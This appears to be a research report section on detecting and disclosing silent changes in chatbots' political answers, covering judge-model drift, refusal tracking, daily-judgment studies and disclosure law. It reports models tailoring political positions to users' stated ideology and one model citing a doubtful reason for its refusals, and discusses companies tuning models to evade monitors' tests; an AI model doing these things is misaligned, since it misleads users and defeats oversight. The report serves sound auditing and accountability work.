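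But B depends on the model as well as the test, and an update can change how a model responds to the same instructions. In the replication, dropping the Post's instructions lowered the left-only share by about 46 points for GPT-5.5 and 29 points for Claude. Two versions of one model may also differ in how much the instructions affect their answers. If an update only made GPT-5.5 better at fitting two arguments into 30 words, its left-only share on the Post's test might fall from 80% to 40% while the share in its unrestricted answers stayed at 34%. A monitor that used only the short format would then report a large political shift that most users would never encounter.

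The best protection is to ask the most important questions in several fixed formats: with and without a length limit, with no stated political identity and with one from each side, and both as a general statement and as a concrete proposal. A similar shift in every format is good evidence that the model's handling of the subject has changed. A shift in only one format suggests that the model now responds differently to that format. This can matter too, since a change that appears only when users say they are conservative would affect conservatives who mention their politics.

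### Freezing the judge model

The judge model is part of the measurement, so replacing it can change every score at once. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three downloadable models grade the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Although the study did not use political texts, a model that judges hedging could fail in the same way, and a chart of its average score would not reveal the problem.

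Hosted judges can also change without notice. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main judge and OpenAI used GPT-5, and outsiders can't keep either model unchanged permanently. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, one judge became unavailable and an upgrade to another moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. A downloaded judge avoids both problems if testers also freeze its instructions, settings and software.

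They may still need a better judge after a few years. A safe replacement takes three steps:

1. Both judges score about 200 saved answers that people have already coded, chosen to cover every subject and every score. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the testers reject it.
2. The new judge rescores all the saved answers from the beginning, or a random sample from each month if there are too many.
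3. The testers publish the new series alongside the old one and never join the two.

Suppose the old judge labeled 30% of March's answers as hedging and the new judge labels 42% of April's that way. If the new judge also labels 41% of March's answers as hedging, the real change is one percentage point, not twelve. Rescoring the old answers with the new judge is much better than converting scores with a formula. A formula can correct for a judge that is uniformly stricter, but not for one that ranks the answers differently. In Zhang and Yang's data, a single formula removed less than 8% of the differences between individual items.

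The 200 coded answers can also reveal an unannounced change in a hosted judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge regrade a fixed set like this at regular intervals. The texts and the human scores stay the same, so any change in the results must come from the judge. Li's method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials. It uses e-values because an ordinary test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the trials in which nothing had changed.

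Human graders drift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of answers from models that had stayed the same. For 17 of 18 models, voters rejected both answers more often over time, with the rate rising by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend for the other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.2 points. People who code new answers should therefore recode some old ones in the same session.

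### Coders from different parties

A frozen judge can still make more errors on one political side than the other. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge like this would largely miss a shift towards the far right.

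Agreement between judge models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of Anthropic's pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test. But most pairs were even-handed, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer only noted that the issue was complex, while Claude rated the same pair unequal. The two judges differed most on Llama 4, which would have seemed to become fairer if Anthropic had switched from Claude to GPT-5 between rounds.

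To check a judge, testers can recruit equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, or the equivalent groups in other countries, to code the same few hundred answers without seeing the dates or model names. They should report the judge's agreement with each group separately, since an average could hide closer agreement with one party. They should also split the month-by-month check of the judge's errors by party, because its agreement with Republican coders could fall from 80% on March's answers to 65% on April's while its agreement with Democrats stayed the same.

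Republicans and Democrats may disagree less than expected about which way a model's answers lean. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford and Dartmouth study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, both groups rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant.

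### Neutrality, accuracy or public opinion

Coders from both parties can agree that an answer leans left and still disagree about whether it should. There are at least three standards for deciding:

- *Neutrality* asks a model to treat opposing views alike. Anthropic trains Claude towards this, but it concedes that nobody has an agreed definition of political bias. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that bias can't be well defined because neutrality isn't.
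- *Accuracy* asks a model to follow the evidence even when one side dislikes the result. The Decoder objects to the Post's categories on these grounds, because some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.
- *Public opinion* compares answers with what people believe, or asks people whether the answers seem slanted. By this standard it counts against GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro that they argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

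Each standard has a drawback. Andrew Hall, a researcher on the Stanford and Dartmouth study, told Harrison that what users think is neutral may be factually wrong, and that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. Accuracy can't settle a conflict between values. Public opinion changes, so a model whose answers stayed the same could seem to move left if testers updated the survey they compare it with. Testers who use such a survey should freeze it along with the judge.

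Suppose a tester asks 20 times a month whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. In March all 20 answers are yes. In April eight are yes and 12 describe scientists as divided. By Fisher's exact test, an unchanged system would produce a gap this large about once in 22,000 comparisons. Someone who values accuracy will consider April's answers worse, and someone who wants both sides heard may consider them fairer, but both can accept that the answers changed. A monitor can therefore report the rise from zero to 12 "divided" answers without deciding who is right. If it reports that the model has become biased, it has to name the standard it used.

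## What long-running studies of political answers have found

Most studies of political bias test one version of a model once. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026), Aksoy, Weber and colleagues argue that such results may soon be out of date because companies update commercial models quickly, often with little notice. Only a few projects have repeatedly asked hosted models the same political questions over weeks or months. They have found real changes, some unannounced, but also jumps that the researchers' own methods may have caused.

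### Sudden steps in autumn 2024

The largest of these projects is Cen and colleagues' study of the 2024 US presidential election. It ran from 23 July to 12 November and used 12,638 prompts, counting every variation in wording. It collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

Nobody could read them all, so the researchers converted each answer into an embedding of 384 numbers. For each question and model they averaged the embeddings over the whole period, then measured how far each day's answer lay from that average:

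distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the day's embedding and v is the average. A distance of 0 means the two point in the same direction, and 1 means they are unrelated. On a chart of these distances over time, gradual drift appears as a slope and an abrupt change as a step.

This measure would not detect a model's answers changing once, exactly halfway through the study. The average would lie midway between the old answers and the new ones, so both would be equally far from it and the chart would stay flat. A clean change around 17 September could have gone undetected for this reason.

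The charts do show three steps, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last has a known cause. OpenAI moved the gpt-4o alias from the May version of the model to the August version, and the step appears only in GPT-4o's answers. The examples that Cen and colleagues give for the other two dates come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web search:

| Date of change | Question | Before | After |
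|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Popular vote by gender | Declines to predict; Harris "is not currently the Democratic nominee" | Apologises and declines; the nominations of Harris and Trump are unconfirmed |
| 24 September | Voters' opinion of Harris | Expects "a net unfavorable rating" | Mentions "the challenges she faces in public perception" |
| 25 September | Popular vote by income | Declines to predict | Declines, but adds that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican |

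Most readers would barely notice the first two changes. Both answers about the nominees were out of date, since Harris had won the nomination on 5 August. The third matters more because the model added an unprompted political generalisation that it had previously left out. The table compares only single answers. The researchers' evidence for lasting change is that similar small differences persisted across many questions.

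The step on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models. A change by the providers is therefore less likely, because two rival companies would have had to alter their models on the same day, and Cen and colleagues had pinned Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku to dated versions. A cause on the researchers' side would fit better. They switched to a different version of the Perplexity model that day, so at least one setting in their software changed. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step, which counts against this explanation, but its answers varied so much from day to day that a small step could have gone unnoticed. A downloaded control model would probably have shown whether the cause was on the researchers' side.

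Gemini's answers varied even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero and given the model no access to the web. When asked about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, it wrote on one day about falling approval ratings and the investigation of Biden's son Hunter, and on a later day about classified documents, Biden's age and the economy. These changes did not follow the news. A monitor that had saved only those two answers might have reported a shift in how Gemini covered Biden.

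With a search tool, Gemini also gave inconsistent answers about which candidate voters trusted more with the economy. Until about 15 September, its answers were that the election was a long way off but polls favoured Harris. Over the next few days, some answers named Harris outright and others described voters as split. The version without search could not look up polls, but it repeatedly cited "a recent poll" in which an unnamed Democratic candidate led 40% to 35%.

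GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly again in mid-October, but only with search enabled. The researchers suspect that their 128-token limit on answers caused this change, because more answers were cut off around that time.

The study also compared how models described the candidates before and after Harris's nomination. Biden's share fell for every trait except "incompetent." Most of the share he lost for "likable" and "charismatic" went to Harris, while most of what he lost for "competent" and "trustworthy" went to Trump. The figures combine models with and without search and cover only two weeks before the nomination, so they can't show whether the news, changes in the models or chance caused these shifts.

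### Refusals about Israel and abortion

AI Watchman, the system that asks models to repeat Wikipedia pages, measures something much narrower than a change of meaning: whether a model refuses. In summer 2025, Dai and colleagues found these average rates:

| System | Refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese text | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, English text | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% |
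| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

The differences between systems are much larger on some subjects. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that China censors, and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

Some systems changed little between rounds. DeepSeek, for example, refused between 94 and 98 of the 3,774 English entries in each of five complete rounds, where pages that belong to several topics count more than once. GPT-4.1 was less consistent. It refused 173 of the 3,121 different pages in some rounds but repeated them in others, while DeepSeek did this with seven pages in English.

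GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose in late August, going from 20% on 18 August to 60% on 1 September for the topic "Israel Global Image". Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have responded to outside pressure over the war in Gaza, since ceasefire talks were in the news.

The percentages make the rise look better supported than it is. Each topic has about ten pages, so GPT-4.1 went from refusing two pages to refusing six. Fisher's exact test gives a p of 0.17 for that difference, and even that overstates the evidence, because this topic was singled out for its steep rise. If GPT-4.1's 173 unstable pages were scattered at random over the 421 topics, the chance that at least one topic would contain four or more of them is between a third and a half. The round of 18 August was also incomplete, with 2,650 entries instead of 3,774, so the earlier rate may be based on even fewer pages. Neither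 GPT-5 nor the moderation filter refused more about Israel in those weeks, which weakens the case for a company-wide policy.

The reasons GPT-4.1 gave for refusing also suggest that its refusals weren't political. In about 70% of them, it cited the length of the text. That explanation is doubtful, because it refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China partly for being too long, yet repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases.

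GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in the round that ended on 2 September. The increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Across all subjects, GPT-5 refused 15 more entries than in its last complete round, in mid-August, so the two abortion refusals may be part of a broader increase.

Dai and colleagues point out that Texas legislators were debating a bill to let private citizens sue distributors of abortion pills. The bill passed on 3 September. Each ten-day round is dated by the day it finished, so GPT-5's refusals came before the vote, some of them perhaps a week before. The explanations in the refusals mentioned dosages and "potentially dangerous procedural details". A safety rule about medical instructions would explain the refusals at least as well as a reaction to Texas politics would.

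The evidence for GPT-4.1 is better. Its refusal rate on abortion reached 30% in the week of 8 September, and the 100-fold reruns described earlier confirmed that it was refusing several of these pages most of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, though they acknowledge that they can only speculate about the cause. They did not do similar reruns for Israel.

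The method could miss changes in two ways. The software detects refusals using phrases that the researchers collected from each model's first round, so it may count a refusal in new wording as compliance. The refusal rate also excludes indirect refusals. In April 2025, for example, the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it instead produced a passage calling the island an "inalienable part of China".

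Incomplete rounds also make changes in refusal rates hard to interpret. DeepSeek moved the name deepseek-chat to its V3.1 model on 21 August, in the middle of the study. The English refusal rate then rose from 2.5% to 4.7%, but that round covered only 1,480 entries. If those happened to include most of the entries that DeepSeek always refuses, the rate would have risen without any change in the model. The study therefore could not measure the effect of this announced release.

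### A small move to the right

*Changing Tunes*, by Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026), follows political positions over a longer period. The researchers wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation, and put them to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed broadly neutral but moved slightly to the right, by amounts that varied by topic and model. They also became less certain and contained more hedging. The shifts often coincided with releases of new model versions.

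These two findings may partly describe the same change. Suppose a scale runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, and a model's unhedged answers average −0.4 while its hedged ones average 0. If the share of hedged answers rises from 20% to 40%, the overall average moves from −0.32 to −0.24. The model seems to have moved right, although its unhedged answers have not changed. Testers would have to score hedged and unhedged answers separately to distinguish the two effects.

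A newer model may also describe a dispute over regulation differently because its training data covers later events, such as a proposed rule taking effect or a court striking it down. Barmettler found that models can look progressive on general principles but centrist on concrete proposals, so a small shift on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

The link with releases is plausible and fits what Cen and colleagues saw in GPT-4o. It also means that much of the drift is to be expected when a company replaces its model. The study gives stronger evidence that successive products differ slightly than that companies secretly change a model while keeping its name.

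### A month of daily judgments

Vasilyev provides the best evidence of changes within named products. Five chatbot configurations judged the same 55 items twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral in Think mode, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 at High effort, and Claude Opus 5 at Max effort. All 16,500 judgments are public.

Forty of the items were actions by US presidents from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term, such as the Affordable Care Act and the universal tariffs. The chatbots scored each action from −5 to +5 for its effect on the American population over 50 years, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and added a comment of up to 100 characters. The other 15 were hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, which the chatbots scored from 1 to 5 for the size of their effect.

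All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order. Averaged across the chatbots, Obama's actions scored +2.65, Biden's +2.04, Trump's first-term actions −0.67 and his second-term actions −2.95. These averages are poor evidence of bias, because Claude Opus 5 helped choose the actions and the prompt named the president responsible for each. This matters less for detecting change, since the items stayed the same all month.

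Ordinary variation was small. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Gemini and the Claude models, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs a day apart differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than that, and the following 24 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14, excluding Mistral.

The new order of the items, rather than drift, probably caused the jump after a single day. Vasilyev shuffled the items every day and used the same order for both of that day's runs, so only runs on the same day received identical prompts. The jump appeared in every chatbot, and one more day of news can hardly change a judgment about a law from 2010. How far an item moved in the list made little difference, which suggests that the chatbots responded to the changed prompt as a whole.

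The design can't fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of a day passing. It could have if the second daily run had used the same order all month while the first run's order kept changing. Differences between days in the fixed-order runs would then come only from drift and sampling noise.

### Claude Sonnet 5's two cutoff dates

In answer to Vasilyev's daily question about its knowledge cutoff, Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026. On six days, 18–21 and 23–24 September, it gave August 2026, and on 28 September it gave both dates at different times. Its judgments differed on those six days too:

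| Measure | "January" days (23) | "August" days (6) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of comments, in characters | 71.0 | 82.5 | <0.0001 |
| Effect of the reforms (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.41 | 0.0004 |
| Expert disagreement about the reforms (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.49 | <0.0001 |
| Actions with a score of zero | 2.1% | 4.6% | 0.02 |

The p-values come from a permutation test over all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. Vasilyev grouped the days by the cutoff answers rather than by picking out days with odd scores.

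The test treats the days as interchangeable, but the six days were almost consecutive. Anything that varies slowly over a month would make neighbouring days alike and the p-values too small. A test that instead slid the same pattern of days along the 30-day calendar could not produce a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04, because the pattern fits in only 24 places. The strongest evidence therefore comes from 22 September, in the middle of the episode. Sonnet gave January as its cutoff that day, and both the length of its comments and its ratings of disagreement returned to their usual levels. The next day, all three went back to what they had been earlier in the episode.

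Because the stated cutoff changed together with the model's style and judgments, Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. This was not the next release, Sonnet 5.5, whose stated cutoff was June 2026 when it appeared on 28 September.

Users could notice the change only by asking the model about itself. It had a modest effect on the model's political judgments. Neither the average size of the model's scores for presidential actions nor its confidence in those scores changed significantly.

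### Mistral's new interface

On 27 September the private mode in Vasilyev's Mistral account acquired a new name, "Temporary chat". The next day the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was merging two older interfaces and moving accounts to the new one in phases. The prompts stayed the same, but the answers changed abruptly:

| Measure | 13–26 September | 27 September–12 October |
|---|---|---|
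| Length of comments on actions, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Average size of action scores, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence about actions (1–5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Effect of the reforms (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Confidence about reforms (1–5) | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Difference between the two daily runs | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other chatbots' average | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Permutation tests with a million random splits of the 30 days gave p = 0.003 for the difference between daily runs and p < 0.0001 for every other measure. For comment length, confidence and distance from the other chatbots, the ranges of daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. Slow variation is a less serious problem here because the break falls on the date the interface changed.

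Mistral's criticism and praise of policies both became milder after the switch, so the table does not show a move to the left or the right. In both cases, its scores moved closer to those of the other chatbots.

Mistral did announce the new interface. In a release notes entry dated 22 September, it said it would move accounts in phases from 14 September, but users could not tell from this when their own accounts would switch. The visible sign of the change was a renamed option. Mistral had previously said that Think used its Magistral reasoning models, but it does not name the model behind the new version in its documentation.

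### Claude Opus 5 before the next release

The third change left even fewer traces. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Opus 5 became markedly more neutral at both effort settings. Its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, and it more often concluded that an action would have no material long-run effect. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for High effort and the second for Max:

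| Measure | Five unusual days | Other days before 22 September | From 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of action scores | 2.04 / 1.97 | 2.80 / 2.89 | 2.81 / 2.86 |
| Confidence about actions | 2.68 / 2.56 | 3.16 / 3.00 | 3.18 / 3.06 |
| Actions with a score of zero | 8.0% / 14.3% | 0.3% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 0.2% |
| Comments with words of doubt | 12.5% / 12.5% | 6.2% / 6.2% | 7.0% / 4.8% |
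| Effect of the reforms | 3.47 / 3.08 | 3.80 / 3.85 | 3.77 / 3.86 |

The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev kept using Opus 5, and its scores were as usual for the rest of the month.

Vasilyev identified these five days by looking at the scores, unlike Sonnet's odd days, so the first two columns are misleading as a test. Suppose nine days differ only by chance and a researcher labels the five with the lowest scores "unusual". The scores of the two groups then can't overlap. There are 126 ways to choose five days from nine, and this split is always among the most extreme, so a permutation test would give a p of 1/126 or 2/126, both below 0.02, even though nothing had happened.

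Vasilyev therefore tested a different split, comparing all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all 21 days from the release onward. This puts four ordinary days in the first group, which weakens the contrast, but 11 of the 12 comparisons were still significant at the 5% level. The exception was the reform scores at High effort (p = 0.055).

This repair is sound but incomplete. The release date doesn't come from the data, but Vasilyev could already see that the episode ended there when choosing it as the dividing line. The 12 comparisons also aren't independent, since a chatbot that gives more zeros will have smaller scores on average. The two effort settings provide more convincing evidence, because they were tested in separate chats and their daily averages still rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.93. The order of the items has too small an effect to explain the episode,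 since reordering normally adds at most 0.2 points. A stricter test would be to predict a similar episode before the next Claude release and then look for it.

Users could see nothing unusual. The comments were as long as before, and Opus gave the same knowledge cutoff every day. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 has a single version, dated 24 July. The cause is unknown, but it must have affected both effort settings. The timing would fit a trial of some new component before the release, or a fault that the company fixed that day. Vasilyev's runs can't show how many other users received these answers.

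### Two releases of Grok

A political change can also affect only some users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this with 7,500 scripted conversations on six AI systems. The simulated user first revealed a political identity through small talk, then asked about a subject such as abortion, pressed twice for a direct answer, and asked the system to guess the user's ideology. Two judge models from different developers scored the answers. An answer that took no position counted as a refusal.

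On abortion, GPT adapted its position to every user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude answered 35% of the strongly conservative users and almost no one else. Grok 4.3 adapted its position to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

The older Grok 3 had accommodated liberals as well. Timoneda describes the newer version as significantly more conservative, but reports that Grok's average position stayed flat between the releases. An average over all users can hide a change in the answers one group receives, particularly if answers to other users move slightly in the opposite direction. A monitor whose test accounts never mention politics would have missed this change.

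This compares two named releases, so it is not evidence of a silent change. It is also less certain than the rest of the study, because Timoneda did not preregister the Grok 3 part and nobody can repeat it now that the model is unavailable.

### Which changes have a known cause

Announced releases account for the clearest differences over the longer periods. These differences include the change that came with the GPT-4o update of October 2024, the change in Grok and much of the drift in *Changing Tunes*. OpenAI had said GPT-5 would refuse less, and AI Watchman found that it refused less than a third as often as GPT-4.1. AI Watchman also found that the newer version of OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 90 entries, compared with 12 for the old one.

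Two changes that occurred under an unchanged name have at least a partial explanation. Mistral replaced the system behind its Think mode, and Anthropic probably served a second configuration of Sonnet 5 for several days.

There is good evidence that Opus 5's answers changed, but the cause is unknown. GPT-4.1 probably did refuse more questions about abortion, also for unknown reasons. The sudden changes in September 2024 may have come from the researchers' software, and the rise in refusals on Israel could be due to chance.

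Only Vasilyev's data allow a direct comparison between changes over time and differences between chatbots, because both use the same scale:

| Scores of presidential actions | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart, without Mistral | 0.46–0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 |
| Mistral, before and after the switch | at least 0.70 |
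| Opus 5 at High effort, unusual days and other days before the release | at least 0.76 |
| Opus 5 at Max effort, unusual days and other days before the release | at least 0.92 |

The third row leaves out the comparison between the two Opus settings, which differed by only 0.38. The last three rows show minimum changes because they come from the average size of the scores. If that average falls by 0.70, the individual scores must have moved by at least 0.70 on average, and by more if some of them grew or changed sign.

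In an ordinary month, switching to another chatbot changes a political judgment more than asking the same one again later. The second row overstates the effect of the delay because it also includes the effect of reshuffling the items daily. But the unannounced changes were as large as the differences between competing chatbots. Opus 5's answers to these questions changed about as much between 21 and 22 September as they would have if the user had switched to Gemini or Mistral.

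## What providers disclose and what the law requires

Vasilyev identified the day Claude Opus 5's unusual answers ended but could not establish their cause. Outsiders learn the cause of such a change only if the company chooses to publish it or the law requires it to. AI companies publish a lot about their models but little about changes to models already in use. Laws on AI models mostly require companies to inform regulators and business customers, not the public.

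### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to measure how well outsiders can follow changes to hosted models. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions about each company, worth up to 37 points in total, and four questions about each of seven hosting services. One person scored them using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. They searched for counterexamples before accepting that no company met a criterion.

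| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a pinned version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on changed behaviour in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A map from aliases to the versions behind them | 2 of 9 |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
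| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| The exact version behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to check that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

The fifth row has two figures because the paper gives both. The disclosures in the chatbot row affect the most people. Seven of the companies run a chat product, and none of them names the exact model version behind it. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

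The average score was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, scored 22, but this was a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI's because the questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

The individual rows are more informative than the totals. Up to nine points depend on how long a company supports a model and how much notice it gives before retiring one, while providing a way to verify the served model would earn one point. A company could raise its rank by keeping old models available for longer, without revealing anything more about changes to them. No question concerns political answers, and the closest is about whether the changelog covers refusals, safety filters and content policy.

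Nobody has independently repeated the scoring, so it is unclear how far the results depend on one person's judgement. Meta's API was also partly behind a waiting list, which limited what the researchers could check. The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a company's score does not show how often it changes its models.

### The chain of custody for GPT-5

A chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable link between an evaluation and the system it describes. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain linking the model name an API returns, the version the company tested for its safety report, and the content policy that applied to that version. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

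GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI published a 40-page system card, a report on the model's safety tests, with scores for several variants and categories of harmful request. The card lists the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers use a pinned version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which pinned version produced which scores. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, so they don't show which edition applied to the tested systems.

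Suppose an auditor finds that gpt-5-2025-08-07 complies with more harmful requests than the card reports. OpenAI may have tested a different version, or it may have changed the model or its safety classifier since the test. The auditor can't tell from public information which explanation is right, so the card isn't a reliable "before" measurement. Published scores for political bias would have the same problem.

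Anthropic comes closest to closing the gap. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, which has a fixed name in the API. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the system answering their requests is the one described in the card.

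Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, provides a stronger link between the identifier and the model. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files, and keeps older versions available under their own hashes. A tester who records a hash in March and calls the same hash in April should reach an identical copy. New weights would have a different hash, so the company could not swap them in under the old identifier.

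OpenAI or Anthropic could publish hashes of their models without giving away secrets, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. The hash would need to cover the system prompt, classifiers and other settings as well as the weights. Customers don't hold these files, so they would have to trust that the company was running what the hash identified, unless an independent auditor checked the servers. A hash can't show whether a change matters, because even a trivial edit changes it. It also can't cover web search results.

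If a tester switches to a different host after a model is retired, the answers from that host form a new series, as they would with any other endpoint. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, so a tester could have kept asking it the same questions there for another 143 days.

### Three triggers for disclosure

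Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three measurable triggers instead, each with its own consequence:

- A *capability trigger* applies when a model's results on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, when its refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The company must then repeat its full safety evaluation.
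- A *drift trigger* applies when answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, by a measure such as the distance between embeddings. The company must then update the model's documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies when the company alters a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, search, routing or the computing time allowed for reasoning. The company must then log the change publicly within a fixed period.

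Suppose a company adds one line to its chatbot's system prompt: "On abortion, describe the main positions and do not endorse one." The capability trigger would probably not apply, because the model still answers and its benchmark scores stay the same. The drift trigger might not apply either. If 20 of the 10,000 test prompts concern abortion and those answers move by an average distance of 0.3, the average for the whole set moves by only 0.0006. Only the component trigger would reliably lead to disclosure, and it doesn't require anyone to measure the answers.

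A much cruder edit, like the one that made Grok praise Hitler in July 2025, would probably set off all three triggers. The value of the component trigger would then depend on its deadline. xAI gave its full explanation four days after the change, which would meet a seven-day deadline but not a 72-hour one.

The component trigger is less useful for accidents, such as the 2025 compiler bug that affected Claude, because a company can't log a change it doesn't know about. Measuring drift regularly would be more likely to prompt an investigation.

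Companies could tune their models to the tests behind the two measured triggers, just as they could tune them to a monitor's public questions. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, which they concede would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Tuning can't defeat the component trigger, which depends on the edit rather than the model's answers. But a company could fail to log an edit, so the measured triggers would still be needed as a check.

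Another weakness is that the paper's numerical thresholds are only examples, so somebody would have to decide how much drift is too much. For political answers, a separate threshold for each subject would work better than a single threshold for the average, but would cause more false alarms.

### The case against announcing every change

Abraham and Bucknall, who are outsiders, predict that companies will resist these rules because they would add costs, invite more audits and reduce the freedom that silent changes allow. OpenAI's own reason for not announcing its GPT-4o update was that it expected the effect to be subtle, which proved to be a poor reason.

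Security is a better argument for withholding details. If a company publishes the exact rule its new safety filter applies, people can use that information to evade the filter. But the company could keep the rule secret and still disclose the date of the change and the subjects affected. For example, "3 May: stricter filter on questions about making weapons" would be enough for a tester to explain a jump in refusals.

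Companies also need to act quickly. xAI, for example, should not have had to leave Grok's instructions in place while it drafted a notice. Companies should be allowed to give notice after an urgent change, but they should still have to give it.

The number of small edits is a more practical difficulty. Announcing every corrected comma and server update would make the important changes hard to find. A machine-readable log would largely solve this, because testers could use software to search it for changes near the date of an alarm. Two of the nine companies already publish their changelogs in such a format, although these feeds omit any change that the changelog omits. A company could also notify users of the few changes it expects them to notice and leave the rest in the log.

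Disclosure of system prompts is especially uneven. Metaxa and Engler say that companies are inconsistent about announcing changes to them, and cite a Stanford index that shows AI companies becoming less transparent overall.

### What current law requires

None of the following rules requires a company to tell the public that a model's political answers have changed.

| Rule | Would a silent change in political answers have to be disclosed? | To whom |
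|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only if it makes the model's documentation out of date | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model |
| US budget office memo on federal purchases | Only if the agency's contract requires updates | The agency |
| Contract clause of the US General Services Administration (GSA) | Yes, if it materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful | The government, within seven days |
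| California's SB 53 | Not as such, but a substantially modified model needs a new report | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, unless it forms part of a safety incident | The state |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) covers the code's documentation measures and includes a standard form for recording the information. Oliver and Bommasani led the drafting of this part of the code.

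The *Transparency Chapter*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires companies that sign to revise their documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including updated versions of the same model. They must also keep earlier editions until ten years after the model went on the market. An investigator in 2032 could therefore compare what a company recorded about its model before and after a change in 2027. The rule covers only the documents, so it would not let the investigator put new questions to the old version of the model.

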